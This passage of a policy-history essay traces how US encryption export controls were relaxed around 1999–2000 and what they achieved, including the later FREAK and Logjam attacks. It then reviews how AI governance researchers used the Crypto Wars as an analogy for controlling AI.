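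Later bills got further in Congress. The Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act, first introduced in 1996, would have removed most of the controls. Five House committees reported on it in 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The Judiciary, Commerce and International Relations committees supported loosening the controls, while the Armed Services and Intelligence committees wrote much more restrictive versions. A Senate committee approved a separate bill to relax the rules, but neither bill became law.

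The day after the September 1999 announcement, McCullagh (1999), in *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change*, doubted that fear of the SAFE bill could explain it. Supporters of the controls could have blocked the bill in the Senate, and the president had threatened to veto it. Those are good reasons to think the bill would have failed that year, but it could still give officials a reason to bargain. Hamre complained that SAFE would have abolished the technical reviews and the reports, the parts of the system he most wanted to keep. He had asked the chairmen of the Armed Services and Intelligence committees to help protect the administration from such a law. Offering the industry most of what it wanted made it easier for the chairmen to argue that Congress did not need to act.

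The government had made concessions in response to bills in Congress before. The 40-bit agreement of 1992 followed one bill, and in 1994 Gore's letter was enough to stop another. By 1999 the industry expected much more in return for not pursuing legislation.

### Other governments would not go along

If other countries let their own companies sell encryption freely, American export controls hurt American firms more and helped the NSA less. The United States therefore tried to persuade its allies to support key escrow. France agreed at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 29 mostly rich countries, but Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland objected. The OECD's 1997 guidelines did not endorse the idea. Britain, an early supporter, began to reconsider after its change of government that May, and in October the European Commission rejected key escrow because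 people who feared monitoring might stay offline.

In December 1998 American diplomats had more success with the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 33 countries coordinated controls on arms and dual-use goods. Its members agreed to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits, which an earlier exemption for software had left uncontrolled. The Global Internet Liberty Campaign's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999) raised the concern that the agreement might undo some of the recent liberalisation.

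The Wassenaar Arrangement did little to close the gap between American firms and their competitors. Ruohonen and Kimppa explain that each member decides for itself which exports to allow, and none can veto another's sale. Germany could put 128-bit software on its control list and still license every export. Israel was not a member, and its best-known security company, Check Point, had the largest share of the firewall market and earned 45 percent of its revenue in the United States.

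The two largest countries in the European Union then moved further away from the American position. In January 1999 France, which had long restricted encryption even at home, announced that it would let people use keys of up to 128 bits. In June the German government said that it would not restrict encryption and wanted to strengthen German companies that made it. American officials could no longer expect other major suppliers to keep similar controls.

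### The Pentagon as a customer

The Defense Department had become much more dependent on commercial technology. Cohen and colleagues recalled that twenty years earlier the department had mostly used its own communications systems on government-owned circuits. By 1999, 95 percent of its communications travelled over public circuits or relied on commercial products. Hamre said in 1998 that one of the department's finance centres paid out $45 million an hour, and that the department had suffered cyber attacks in the past year.

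The Defense Department would benefit if software companies built good encryption into their ordinary products, which the export rules had discouraged. However, it could already buy strong American encryption, and in 1998 Hamre still wanted key recovery for the department's own systems. The department's interest in better commercial products probably made defence officials more willing to accept looser export rules, but it does not explain why the government loosened them for nearly every private customer in the world.

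### The case that industry was decisive

Jarvis and Martin made the most detailed attempt to find out which pressure mattered most. In early 2021 they interviewed eleven people who had been involved, including Baker, Reinsch and Bruce McConnell, who had helped lead the White House working group on encryption. They concluded that the government abandoned key escrow mainly because industry persuaded it that the policy would stop American technology companies from growing abroad.

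McConnell called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Reinsch did not think any one cause was enough, but remembered fierce resistance from companies whose cooperation the scheme needed. Dorothy Denning also gave industry perhaps the largest role, and her account is useful because she had been Clipper's best-known defender and had little reason to flatter the winning side. James Bidzos, the president of RSA Data Security, recalled that President Clinton told him at a fundraiser in late 1997 that he had the better argument, but that the heads of the CIA, the NSA and the FBI were all urging caution.

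The interviewees were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, and only a fifth of the people Jarvis and Martin approached agreed to an interview. Lobbyists may also overrate their own influence. More seriously, Jarvis and Martin explain the end of key escrow, which they place in late 1997, but not the export relaxations that followed. The written rules changed later. Firms had to submit key recovery plans until September 1998, and even the January 2000 rule kept a special export route for key recovery products. Late 1997 is better understood as when officials stopped believing the policy would work.

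The order of events fits well with the explanation that industry pressure led the government to relax the controls. In March 1998 Gore asked officials to intensify their talks with technology companies. The companies suggested a technical centre to help the FBI deal with encrypted evidence, which gave law enforcement something in return for looser rules. The first major relaxation came six months after the talks began, and the administration promised to review the policy again within a year.

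Hamre denied that corporate pressure had led to the 1999 decision. He said that defence and intelligence officials had written the first draft of the new policy because the old rules had become so complicated that they led to mistakes and created security risks. Hamre had just read a news report accusing the White House of sacrificing national security to the technology industry, so he had good reason to present the change as the Pentagon's idea. The controls that survived suggest that his side had real influence over the terms. But defence officials could have written the draft after realising that Congress would otherwise impose something worse.

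### Did the courts force the change?

Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, disagreed with the other interviewees. He thought industry had little influence and that court rulings and public anger over privacy had brought key escrow "to its knees". But McConnell recalled that the policy papers sent to the president, which the Justice Department reviewed, never mentioned the lawsuits as relevant. Jarvis and Martin note that the department might have had reasons to play down its own legal problems, but if it did, it is hard to see how the cases could have influenced the officials making the decision.

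The timing also suggests that the courts were not the main cause. Judge Patel had ruled against the licensing system twice by August 1997, but the September 1998 relaxation came more than a year later and mostly helped companies selling finished products. The appeals panel sided with Daniel Bernstein in May 1999, but the White House fact sheet announcing the new policy four months later still contained no exemption for source code.

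The courts probably did affect the January 2000 rule. The rule freed the kind of source code that Bernstein had wanted to publish, and the 30-day limit and an appeal process partly met the judges' complaints about the old system. The government also still faced a rehearing of Bernstein's case that it could lose. However, the Bureau of Export Administration said the exemption was meant to take account of open-source software development. Both motives may have contributed, but neither explains the much larger concessions to commercial software.

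### Did officials decide that control was futile?

Mitch Kapor, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, thought that people inside the government had realised they could not win. McConnell remembered a general feeling by late 1997 that "the horses [are] out of the barn". That supports Kapor's view, but officials considered some kinds of encryption harder to control than others, and some more worrying.

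According to Baker, the NSA always knew that criminals and hobbyists could write their own encryption programs, but it expected them to make mistakes it could exploit. He said the agency would have tolerated those programs if it could have kept every company with more than $10 million in annual revenue out of encryption. Programs like PGP were not much of a threat because most people found them too hard to use. The agency worried about popular products that encrypted automatically, and for most of the 1990s those came from American firms.

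By the end of the 1990s, the NSA faced the prospect that foreign buyers would get their encryption from foreign firms instead of American ones. Reinsch told Jarvis and Martin that if foreigners were going to buy encryption anyway, it was better that they bought an American product than an Israeli, Russian or French one "that we didn't know anything about". This links the argument that the controls were futile to the argument that they hurt American industry, because whenever a customer switched to a foreign supplier, an American company lost a sale and the NSA knew less about what that customer was using. It also explains why officials fought for reviews and reports after they had stopped trying to prevent most sales.

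The agencies may have believed that they could read encrypted messages by other means. McCullagh pointed to a bill, sent to Congress by the White House with the 1999 policy, that would have let prosecutors use decrypted evidence without revealing how they had obtained it. Hamre spoke of a large research programme and said that he could not discuss parts of its budget. A 2010 British intelligence document, leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, described a decade of aggressive NSA work to break widely used internet encryption, which would put the start of that work at around 2000. The timing is suggestive, but it does not show that the NSA accepted looser controls because it already had another way in. The agency could have begun the work because it had lost the public argument.

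### Between 1993 and 1999

Diffie and Landau call the January 2000 rules the outcome of "a protracted tug of war" between the computer industry and the government. They place that struggle in the context of larger changes, which Ruohonen and Kimppa summarise: the end of the Cold War, the growth of computing and communications, deregulation of finance and telecommunications, and the spread of world trade. These changes explain why the controls became steadily harder to defend. They explain the timing less well, because the Cold War ended before the government announced Clipper, and the controls outlasted the Cold War by most of a decade.

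When the Cantwell bill was introduced, the administration still had an alternative to offer. Clipper was only seven months old, and officials could argue that better key escrow would soon let companies export strong encryption that police could still decrypt. By September 1998, officials had tried government key holders, private key holders and export incentives, and had nothing left to propose that companies and allied governments would accept.

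The industry had also become more important and better organised. In 1993 it was mostly asking for permission to enter future markets. By 1999 banks and shops were using the internet for business, and companies such as Brokat showed what delay could cost. Microsoft had spent years building opposition to the controls through trade associations and supporting civil-liberties groups. Baker thought "Silicon Valley plus the privacy community usually wins", but privacy campaigners would probably not have won alone.

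Law enforcement gave up the most in 1999, because the FBI was promised money and technical help but given no new power to obtain readable messages. As late as July, Attorney General Janet Reno warned Congress about criminals using commercial encryption. In September she supported the new policy, though she acknowledged that it would lead more criminals and terrorists to use encryption.

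## What the controls achieved while they lasted

Most accounts agree with Fortune's *Apple and the FBI re-enact the 90s crypto wars* (2014) that the US government "eventually lost the Crypto Wars", but this describes how the public dispute ended more than what the controls did before 2000. Officials wanted to keep strong encryption from determined adversaries, slow its routine use by everyone else, and keep some influence over the companies that made it. The controls did worse at some of these aims than at others.

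### Determined adversaries

The controls failed against anyone abroad who sought strong encryption, because they could download PGP or buy one of hundreds of foreign products. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington research group, concluded that the controls had "no discernible impact on national security". Kehl and colleagues quote this conclusion and the institute's projection that American companies would lose between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. But some adversaries may have used weak American products out of habit or carelessness, and outsiders could not know how often because they could not see what the NSA was reading.

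The law professor Michael Froomkin wrote in 1996 that a major goal of American policy was to keep strong mass-market encryption from becoming widely available abroad. The controls did better at this than at stopping determined adversaries, which may never have been their main purpose.

### Slowing routine use

Netscape's browser offers a partial comparison with a world without export controls, because the company was already selling Americans a 128-bit version that foreigners could not download. The export rules clearly delayed strong encryption for foreign customers who relied on that browser. Most private customers abroad had to wait until January 2000 for American products with no limit on key length. Banks could avoid some of the delay by buying from companies such as Brokat, but ordinary users were unlikely to go to that trouble.

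The effect on Americans is harder to measure, since they could legally use any encryption they liked. Many used weak encryption anyway, because their software came with it. Most American users of Netscape's browser had the 40-bit version, and Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module. Leung explains that uncertainty about licences led firms to plan cautiously and build to the "lowest common denominator".

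The FBI conceded that the controls "may well have slowed" the spread and sales of encryption in the United States, although they were supposed to leave the domestic market alone. This is weak evidence of how much they slowed it, because the FBI was giving an impression and had reason to think well of a policy that held encryption back.

Other obstacles slowed the spread of encryption. Leung cites surveys from the 1990s which found that few people used it regularly and many organisations did not know its benefits. Some organisations were wary of it because of the regulatory disputes, so the controls may have discouraged even people they did not cover.

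Encryption use also grew less than many people expected after the controls ended, which suggests that the controls had not been the main obstacle. But the analysts Leung cites blame incompatible standards, which they trace partly to the old division between domestic and export-grade products. If they are right, the controls kept slowing adoption after they ended. This explanation is less convincing for later years. Apple and Google did not announce that they would encrypt phones by default until September 2014, more than 14 years after the rules changed.

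The evidence therefore indicates that the controls delayed strong encryption by several years for foreign users of popular American software, and by a smaller, unknown amount for Americans. A policy meant to cause delay can succeed even though the delay ends, so whether this one did depends on what the NSA gained from it. While a foreign company used export-grade software, the agency could read any of the company's messages it chose to attack. The delay also gave the agency time to develop other methods.

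There are two reasons to value the delay less. Even weak encryption hindered mass interception, and the delay came early in the internet's history. Medical records, tax returns and most banking moved online later, when strong encryption was already available.

### Influence over industry

Licensing let the NSA see new products early, and Kehl and colleagues point out that it also let officials influence how those products were designed. If the government readily licensed products with one algorithm and refused those with another, firms had a reason to adopt the first. The 1992 agreement on 40-bit keys worked this way because it covered only two named algorithms.

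Unclear rules could have a similar effect. John Gilmore of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said in 1994 that the government benefited from "leaving this line fuzzy", because people who had the right to export feared they did not. Gilmore opposed the controls, and officials may have left the rules vague through neglect, but a cautious company would have held back from exporting either way.

The NSA could also influence companies that wanted to work with it. Under a programme it set up in the 1980s, a company could propose a security product for the agency to vet. If the NSA approved, the two worked together to bring the product to market. The company gained government customers, and the agency saved money and examined commercial products before their release.

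The NSA could persuade a company to shorten a key or change a design, but the government could not get the industry to build key escrow into its products.

### Export-grade encryption in 2015

The controls also weakened internet security long after the government relaxed them. In the mid-1990s, the engineers designing SSL (later TLS), the protocol that protects web traffic, included deliberately weak encryption options alongside the strong ones to comply with the export rules. Many servers still accepted the weak options fifteen years after the rules changed.

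Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, explains in *Attack of the week* (2015) why experts had not worried about weak encryption. They thought that a modern browser would end up with strong encryption whatever else the server offered, that almost no servers still offered the weak kind, and that breaking a weak key for every connection would be too much work.

In March 2015, Karthikeyan Bhargavan of the French research institute INRIA and his colleagues announced an attack called FREAK, which showed that all three assumptions were unsafe. When a browser connects to a secure website, it lists the kinds of encryption it can use and the server chooses one. An attacker who controls part of the network between them can change this list to request export-grade encryption. The server then sends a weak RSA public key of 512 bits. Public keys need to be much longer than the keys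 in the 40-bit rule because factoring a number is far easier than trying every key of the same length. The browser should have rejected the unrequested weak key, but a bug made many browsers accept it. An attacker who had factored the key could then read and alter everything sent between the browser and the server.

Factoring a 512-bit key took hours and cost about $100. A server often kept the same weak key until someone restarted it, so an attacker could break the key once and use it for days. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that researchers broke the export-grade key of the NSA's public website. This let them insert content into the site but gave them no access to the agency's internal network.

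Later that year, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues described a related attack, Logjam, on the Diffie-Hellman method of agreeing on a key. The method uses a large prime number, which the export rules had limited to 512 bits. Most of the work of breaking it depends only on the prime, and more than 92 percent of the vulnerable servers used one of the same two primes. After a week of computing for each prime, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute. Logjam worked even when the browser had no faults, because the protocol itself was flawed. The server's signed message did not indicate whether the server had chosen export-grade encryption.

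To find out how many servers were at risk, the researchers scanned the public internet with software that offered each secure web server export-grade encryption and recorded whether it accepted. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) ran such scans daily for FREAK. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) adds figures for a third attack, DROWN, which exploited a version of the protocol that had been in use for only about a year, in 1995.

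| Attack | Date of scan | Secure sites at risk among the million most popular domains | Servers at risk among those with certificates that browsers trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | 3 March 2015 | 9.6% | 36.7% |
| Logjam | March 2015 | 8.4% | 3.4% |
| DROWN | 1 March 2016 | 25% | 22% |

The DROWN attack could endanger even a web server that no longer supported SSLv2, the 1995 protocol, if it shared a key with another machine that did, such as a mail server. Only 10 percent of the trusted web servers still supported SSLv2, but more than twice as many were open to attack.

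These figures measure how many servers were exposed, not how many people were harmed. An attacker had to control part of the connection, which Virus Bulletin thought made FREAK more useful to intelligence services than to ordinary criminals. The victim also had to be using a vulnerable browser. In the days after the announcement, 18 percent of page loads on the researchers' test site came from vulnerable browsers, but Adrian warns that this sample was biased and that companies were already fixing their software.

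Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the rules before engineers drafted the 1996 version of the protocol. That is fair, since the engineers had no other reason to include a deliberately weak option. But programmers and website operators kept the weakness in place. The developers of Apache, a popular web server program, added the most common 512-bit prime in 2005, five years after the government had relaxed the rules.

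Operators fixed many servers quickly once they knew about the problem. Within a week of the FREAK announcement, the share of trusted servers accepting export-grade RSA fell from 36.7 to 6.5 percent, and a year later it was 1.8 percent. Popular sites were slower. A week after the announcement, Durumeric and colleagues still listed the websites of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission as vulnerable.

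Adrian and colleagues write that the government meant the 512-bit limit to ensure that only the NSA could break the encryption. After twenty years of faster computers and better mathematics, anyone with $100 could break it. By then the users at risk included Americans with modern browsers, whom the export rules were never meant to affect.

### Access by other means

Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed how the NSA had pursued access to encrypted communications after losing the public argument. Its highly classified Bullrun programme aimed to defeat the encryption that protected web traffic and internet phone calls. According to Leung, the programme's methods included breaking into computer networks, working with companies, and cooperating with foreign intelligence agencies.

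The NSA also tried to influence technical standards. Computers generate keys with a random-number generator, and anyone who can predict its output can work out the keys, however long they are. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out a possible back door in Dual EC, a generator in a NIST standard. The Snowden documents later indicated that the NSA had deliberately promoted a weak generator. (Leung places the generator in a different NIST standard, SHA-3, but cites the 2007 work, which concerns Dual EC.) Users who didn't know a standard had been weakened could not refuse it the way customers could refuse Clipper.

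The leaks showed that technology firms had quietly helped, to different degrees, with Prism, an NSA programme that collected the internet communications and stored data of foreigners. Telephone companies were generally more willing to give the authorities stored data than Yahoo and Google were, and those two publicly resisted some police requests. The NSA also collected traffic that Yahoo and Google each sent between their own data centres, without the companies' help.

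Other documents described large-scale decryption of virtual private networks (VPNs), which organisations use to send private traffic over the internet. The NSA aimed to recover 100,000 keys an hour. Adrian and colleagues suggest that it may have used the same shortcut as Logjam on a much larger scale. About two-thirds of the VPN servers they could assess preferred a single 1,024-bit prime. They estimated that the hardware to prepare an attack on that prime within a year might cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which the NSA could probably afford. This explanation fits the documents but is unproven, since the NSA also planted software on some VPN devices and may have had other methods.

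### What the state kept

These disclosures support the argument that the government lost the public dispute over encryption but kept much of its access. In 2013 the NSA was still reading a great deal of encrypted traffic, though nobody outside the agencies knows how much. The new access was less dependable than escrow would have been, because a method that exploits a flaw stops working once someone fixes it.

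The argument applies better to the NSA than to the FBI. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to help it unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case after reportedly finding another way into the phone. Key escrow would have given the police a routine way into every device it covered, rather than into a single phone.

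Critics reply that hidden access damaged trust and eventually made the agencies' work harder. Kehl and colleagues, who favour strong encryption, write that consumer trust in American technology companies plummeted after the Snowden disclosures. They may overstate the loss, but more companies did then encrypt their web traffic, devices and messages by default. The exposure of the NSA's secret methods thus hastened the routine use of encryption that export controls had once delayed.

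The loss of trust also hurt the NSA's other mission, protecting American communications. Adrian and colleagues report that by 2015 cryptographers were suspicious of a widely used set of NIST standards because the NSA had influenced their design, even though nobody knew of any weakness in them. Engineers were already preparing alternatives.

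## How AI governance writers used the episode before 2023

In the late 2010s, AI policy researchers wanted to know how much control a government could have over a technology that companies and universities were building. AI was usually compared to nuclear weapons, and Sam Altman likened it to nuclear fission in 2017. Because governments had built nuclear weapons themselves, some researchers turned instead to encryption, where the US government had tried to control software that other people were writing.

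### Nuclear weapons and encryption as comparisons

The US government developed the first nuclear weapons in secret, with public money. The weapons needed enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to produce and can't be copied like a computer file. After the war, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about making nuclear weapons secret from the moment it existed, even if a private researcher discovered it with private money.

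*AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021) reviewed ten tools the US government could use to influence AI and ranked this "born secret" doctrine as the least likely to be used. The doctrine had been easier to introduce for nuclear research because the government was already paying for the work and doing it in secret. Even so, nobody knows whether it is constitutional. In 1979 the Energy Department sued a magazine, *The Progressive*, to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case when similar information appeared elsewhere.

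Companies were paying for most of the leading AI research, and private industry did 96 percent of American semiconductor research and development. Fischer and colleagues expected that if Congress declared AI research secret, researchers would challenge the law under the First Amendment and companies would sue or consider leaving the country.

Encryption looked much more like AI. Private firms and academics were developing it, it was easy to copy in large numbers, and it was useful to both banks and spies. Their early histories were less alike, because the NSA once had cryptography almost to itself and no agency ever had such a lead in AI.

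The government also had a financial hold over academic cryptographers. Leung recounts that in 1977 the NSA told Fred Weingarten, who ran computer research at the National Science Foundation, that it alone had legal control over cryptography research. Weingarten challenged this, and the agency settled for reviewing the foundation's grant applications. He warned that even this would miss a lot, because the discoveries that troubled the NSA most tended to come unexpectedly from theoretical computer science. The government had far less of this hold over a company like Google, which paid for its own AI research. In both respects, AI looked harder to control than encryption had been.

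### Four features that AI shares with cryptography

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, made an early and brief version of the comparison. Their report came out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, and the passage on cryptography is one paragraph in an appendix of questions for further research. They list four similarities:

- Both run on general-purpose hardware.
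- Both consist of algorithms, which are not physical objects.
- Both have a very wide range of legitimate uses.
- Both can protect people as well as harm them.

They infer from this that the "default control measures" for AI might resemble those governments had applied to cryptography. They warn that this may be a path to avoid, or at least to take very cautiously, because export controls had worked badly on encryption and network security tools.

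The inference holds only if officials treat similar technologies in similar ways, a premise Brundage and colleagues leave unstated. The four features explain why encryption was hard to control, but not why a government would choose the same methods again. The premise gained some support in November 2018, nine months after the report appeared, when the Commerce Department asked for public comments on whether to control exports of AI and other emerging technologies.

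The similarities themselves were less certain. The same appendix notes that AI increasingly ran on specialised chips, which weakens the first similarity. It also suggests that developers could keep their code in a few secure data centres and let people use it remotely under agreed conditions. Encryption cannot be offered this way to anyone who wants secrecy, because a user who sends a readable message to someone else's server has already revealed it. An encryption program has to run on the user's own device, so its maker has to distribute copies.

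The list also leaves out the resources needed to make the product. Philip Zimmermann wrote the first version of PGP largely alone. Brundage and colleagues do note elsewhere that the less a developer publishes about an AI system, the more skill and computing power others need to reproduce it. If they need a lot of both, only a few organisations can build a substitute, and a government has far fewer suppliers to worry about than in the 1990s, when there were hundreds of foreign encryption products.

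### Software, chips and the machines that make chips

While the Commerce Department was considering the 245 public comments it had received, Leung, Fischer and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Export Controls in the Age of AI* that Washington was turning to a twentieth-century tool. They wrote that export controls work when two conditions hold. First, the country imposing them, alone or with its allies, must supply enough of the market that refusing to sell makes the product scarce. Second, the product must be feasible to control, which is easiest when it is large, tangible and exported through a few ports.

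Most components of AI failed both tests. The United States had a clear monopoly on very few of them, and an algorithm could leave the country on a thumb drive or over any internet connection. The evidence cited for the second point was encryption, which had spread despite the controls. The exception was the equipment and expertise needed to design and make the processors that run AI, where a small number of democracies still had an edge.

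Leung and colleagues added that much valuable knowledge is in people's heads, so a government might be tempted to restrict who can work with whom, as the deemed-export rules had done with foreign cryptographers. They thought this would backfire because more than half of the top AI researchers working in the United States were foreign nationals, and the largest group came from China.

Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, reached almost the same conclusion without mentioning encryption. Flynn compared general-purpose AI software, such as Google's TensorFlow, to a machine shop in which people make specialised tools. Companies gave this software away because they gained from its wide use, so a control on its spread would have had to work against their commercial interests. American encryption firms also wanted foreign customers, but because they sold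 their products, they could at least limit who received them.

The machines that make advanced chips were closer to enriched uranium than to PGP, in that they could not be downloaded and a stolen one would have been hard to hide. Firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands sold about 94 percent of them. A single company made the most advanced photolithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. It produced a few dozen a year at about $116 million each and could not keep up with demand.

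Flynn argued for strict controls on chipmaking equipment first, and only narrow controls on chips, aimed at particular users and purposes. US export controls had once stopped Intel from supplying processors for a Chinese supercomputer, the TaihuLight. Its builders used Chinese processors instead, and in less than a year and a half it was the fastest supercomputer in the world, a title it held for two years. American export rules had helped the German encryption company Brokat in much the same way. Flynn thinks a Chinese firm may have made the TaihuLight's processors with imported American equipment.

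This division between software and hardware is persuasive, but neither of Flynn's software categories fits a trained model that can do many tasks. Flynn assumed that a trained AI system could do only one narrow task, and thought that existing rules already covered the dangerous ones. Yet OpenAI's language model GPT-2, which could do many tasks, was already in the news. In 2019 OpenAI had at first declined to release it in full because of possible misuse, and Flynn cites the angry reaction as a sign of how researchers would respond to government limits on sharing.

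The encryption evidence in the 2019 article is also weaker than it appears. Leung and colleagues describe the Cold War controls as a way of "denying or delaying" Soviet access to technology. By that standard, the encryption controls were not a complete failure, since they delayed many foreign users' access to strong encryption. Someone who thought a few years' delay in AI was very valuable could read the same history as an argument for controls.

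Their other example is weaker still. They write that a 1999 law putting communications satellites on the munitions list contributed to a fall in the American share of the satellite components market from 90 percent in 1995 to 56 percent in 1999. The law came in the last year of that period, so it cannot explain much of the fall.

### Secrecy orders and voluntary review

Fischer and colleagues included a long appendix on cryptography because the government had used so many tools against it. They asked which tools officials were likely to use on AI but made no recommendations. Their answers roughly matched how well each tool had worked in practice.

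| Tool | Use on cryptography | Expected use on AI, as of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Central to policy until 2000 | Already in use, more likely to follow |
| Secrecy orders on patent applications | Two well-known orders in 1978, both withdrawn | Perhaps a few already, extensive use highly unlikely outside a crisis |
| Voluntary review of papers before publication | Recommended in 1981, with partial cooperation | Unlikely unless security fears rose substantially |

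A secrecy order applies only to a patent application, and AI researchers usually put their results online almost at once, so there might be nothing left to keep secret by the time an official read the application. The size and culture of the AI field were both problems for voluntary review. The cryptographers of 1981 were a small group, whereas thousands of people were publishing on AI and competing to publish first.

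The appendix describes voluntary review more favorably than the practice's reputation would suggest. The NSA made few requests, sometimes asked for minor changes, and in some cases helped researchers avoid secrecy orders or get them lifted. The government mainly feared that an author would publish a "blockbuster paper" without submitting it for review.

All this reasoning assumed that AI researchers wanted to publish. A company that withholds its best results for commercial reasons has less to lose from a request for secrecy. Fischer and colleagues also allowed an exception for "concrete and compelling threats to national security", and the NSA could cite a threat of that kind when it asked AI companies to pause cryptography research in 2026.

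### Leung's model of a technology's life

Jade Leung's doctoral thesis, finished in July 2019, used the episode more ambitiously, to investigate whether the politics of major new technologies follow a pattern regular enough to predict what would happen with AI. The thesis covers what it calls strategic general purpose technologies, which have uses across the economy and could create vast wealth and substantially affect national security. States, firms and researchers all try to influence these technologies because so much is at stake.

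In the model, such a technology passes through three phases: emergence and promise, commercialisation and proliferation, and consolidation and contestation. Firms want profit, researchers want to pursue their research, and the state wants economic growth, military leadership and protection from risks. Research funding, the ability to innovate, the law and public concern help or hinder these groups.

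The balance changes as the technology matures. At first, the state pays for much of the research because it can tolerate more risk than a company, and researchers matter a great deal because the main obstacles are scientific. Later, firms have more money and are better at turning discoveries into products, so the state depends on them for technology it once had in its own laboratories. The state also has more reason to worry about where the technology is going, and it can still make laws. The model therefore predicts both closer cooperation between states and firms and more conflict over exports.

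Leung tested the model on aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States. Cryptography qualifies as a case because it makes online payments and private communication possible, has protected military secrets since ancient times, and can hide criminals and hostile states. Calling it a general purpose technology is a slight stretch, because nearly every industry uses encryption for much the same purpose. A restriction on AI would affect a much wider range of activities than a restriction on encryption.

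The three cases also differ in how close the industry was to the government. Aerospace grew out of the Cold War and still depended on government contracts. Biotechnology came from civilian research, and an early international norm against biological weapons limited the military's involvement. Cryptography fell in between, since it began in secret within the intelligence agencies and later became a commercial industry outside them.

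The table gives the thesis's verdict on how each relationship changed as the technology matured.

| Relationship | Model | Aerospace | Biotechnology | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State depends on firms' technology | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger |
| State tries to stop firms spreading technology | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger |
| Public objects to firms selling to the state | Stronger | Not relevant | Not relevant | Stronger |
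| State supports research | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker |
| State tries to stop researchers spreading knowledge | Stronger | Not relevant | Stronger | Stronger |
| Firms support research | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger |
| Researchers clash with firms over ethics | Stronger | Not relevant | Stronger | Not relevant |

### How well cryptography fitted

The model matches 16 of the 21 results in the table, including six of the seven for cryptography. It misses the one in the last row. Cryptographers had little reason to quarrel with the firms because both were fighting the government.

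Two of the six matches are doubtful. The thesis records a growing conflict over researchers spreading knowledge, but its own narrative describes the conflict fading. By the 1980s the NSA had turned most of its attention to commercial products and left academic cryptographers "largely unmonitored". Leung concludes that the law did not constrain these researchers much. The lawsuits of the 1990s revived the conflict for a time, but it did not grow steadily.

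The conflict with firms peaked in the 1990s, eased after the government gave up most of its controls, and flared again after the Snowden leaks of 2013, so it did not grow steadily either. Leung had to give cryptography two periods of contestation, while aerospace and biotechnology each had one. Between those two periods, the NSA approved public algorithms for classified information and paid the company Certicom $25 million to license its important encryption patents. The model's upward trend does not explain why the state would retreat and then cooperate for a decade.

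Leung adds three factors to account for the results that did not fit. One is whether a technology began in defence or in civilian life. A state that first meets a technology as a weapon will think about security before economic growth, and may restrict the technology more. Leung classes cryptography as a defence technology because the NSA nurtured it in secret, but acknowledges that academics developed its modern form separately. The thesis's account, however, starts in 1970, shortly before university researchers and a computer company with a bank as a customer became the leading figures. From that starting point, one could as easily call cryptography a civilian technology. AI is just as hard to classify. The Defense Department's research agency funded much of the early work, but firms and universities led the progress of the 2010s.

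Another factor is whether firms depend on the state as a customer. Aerospace firms needed government contracts, so officials could largely set the terms. Encryption firms did not need them, and the government's order for several thousand telephones with the Clipper chip was too small to determine what the rest of the market bought.

The last factor is quiet cooperation by firms. In the model, companies that helped the state would lose standing with the public, but Leung found that only some of them did. Apple and Google, which sold to consumers and cared about their reputations, resisted publicly, while less visible companies cooperated. According to Reuters, the NSA paid RSA, the encryption company that had campaigned against the export limits, $10 million to make a weak random-number generator the default in its products. By 2010, private contractors were receiving 70 percent of the American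 intelligence budget.

Visibility is only part of the explanation, since telephone companies were among the most cooperative even though millions of customers know their names. They also operate mostly within one country under close regulation, as Leung notes elsewhere, which gives them a strong reason to stay on good terms with the government. Some of the cooperation was also unwilling. The government reportedly threatened to fine Yahoo $250,000 a day if it refused to join the Prism programme.

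This part of the thesis is the most useful correction to the popular story that the technology industry stood together against the state in the Crypto Wars. It suggests asking which AI companies depend on the government, and for what, before predicting how any of them will behave.

### What Leung predicted for AI

By the thesis's reckoning, AI emerged between 1956 and 2012 and had been commercialising since 2013. The period of heaviest conflict was therefore still to come. Leung made four main predictions:

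- The state would become more willing and more able to control the development and spread of AI, through tools such as export controls.
- AI firms would come under more pressure to serve national defence and security.
- The industry would divide into firms that refused such work on ethical grounds and firms that accepted it with little public criticism.
- Researchers would lose political influence.

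Two of these went against common opinion at the time. Many people thought big technology companies had become too powerful to regulate. Researchers also seemed to be gaining influence, since Google had recently withdrawn from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, after staff protests. Leung expected that influence to fade, as it had when cryptography and biotechnology moved from scientific discovery to commercial products.

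The cryptography case gives mixed support for this last prediction. Firms became much more important after the 1970s, but individual researchers still mattered in the 1990s. Matt Blaze embarrassed the government over Clipper, and eleven experts forced it to defend the security of key recovery. They had influence because they understood the systems and did not work for the government. Industry employment is a better reason than the history of cryptography to expect AI researchers to lose influence, because a researcher whose employer owns the model, the data and the computers has less room to act as an outside critic. Many leading AI researchers already worked for companies by 2019, and in 2017 Google contributed more papers than any university to one of the field's main conferences.

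The July 2019 prediction that the government would use export controls more partly described what officials were doing at the time. In 2018 Congress had told the Commerce Department to consider controls on emerging technologies, and the department had already named AI among them. The predictions also had no dates or amounts, so only a very long period of government inactivity could prove them wrong.

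### Predicting controls and advising against them

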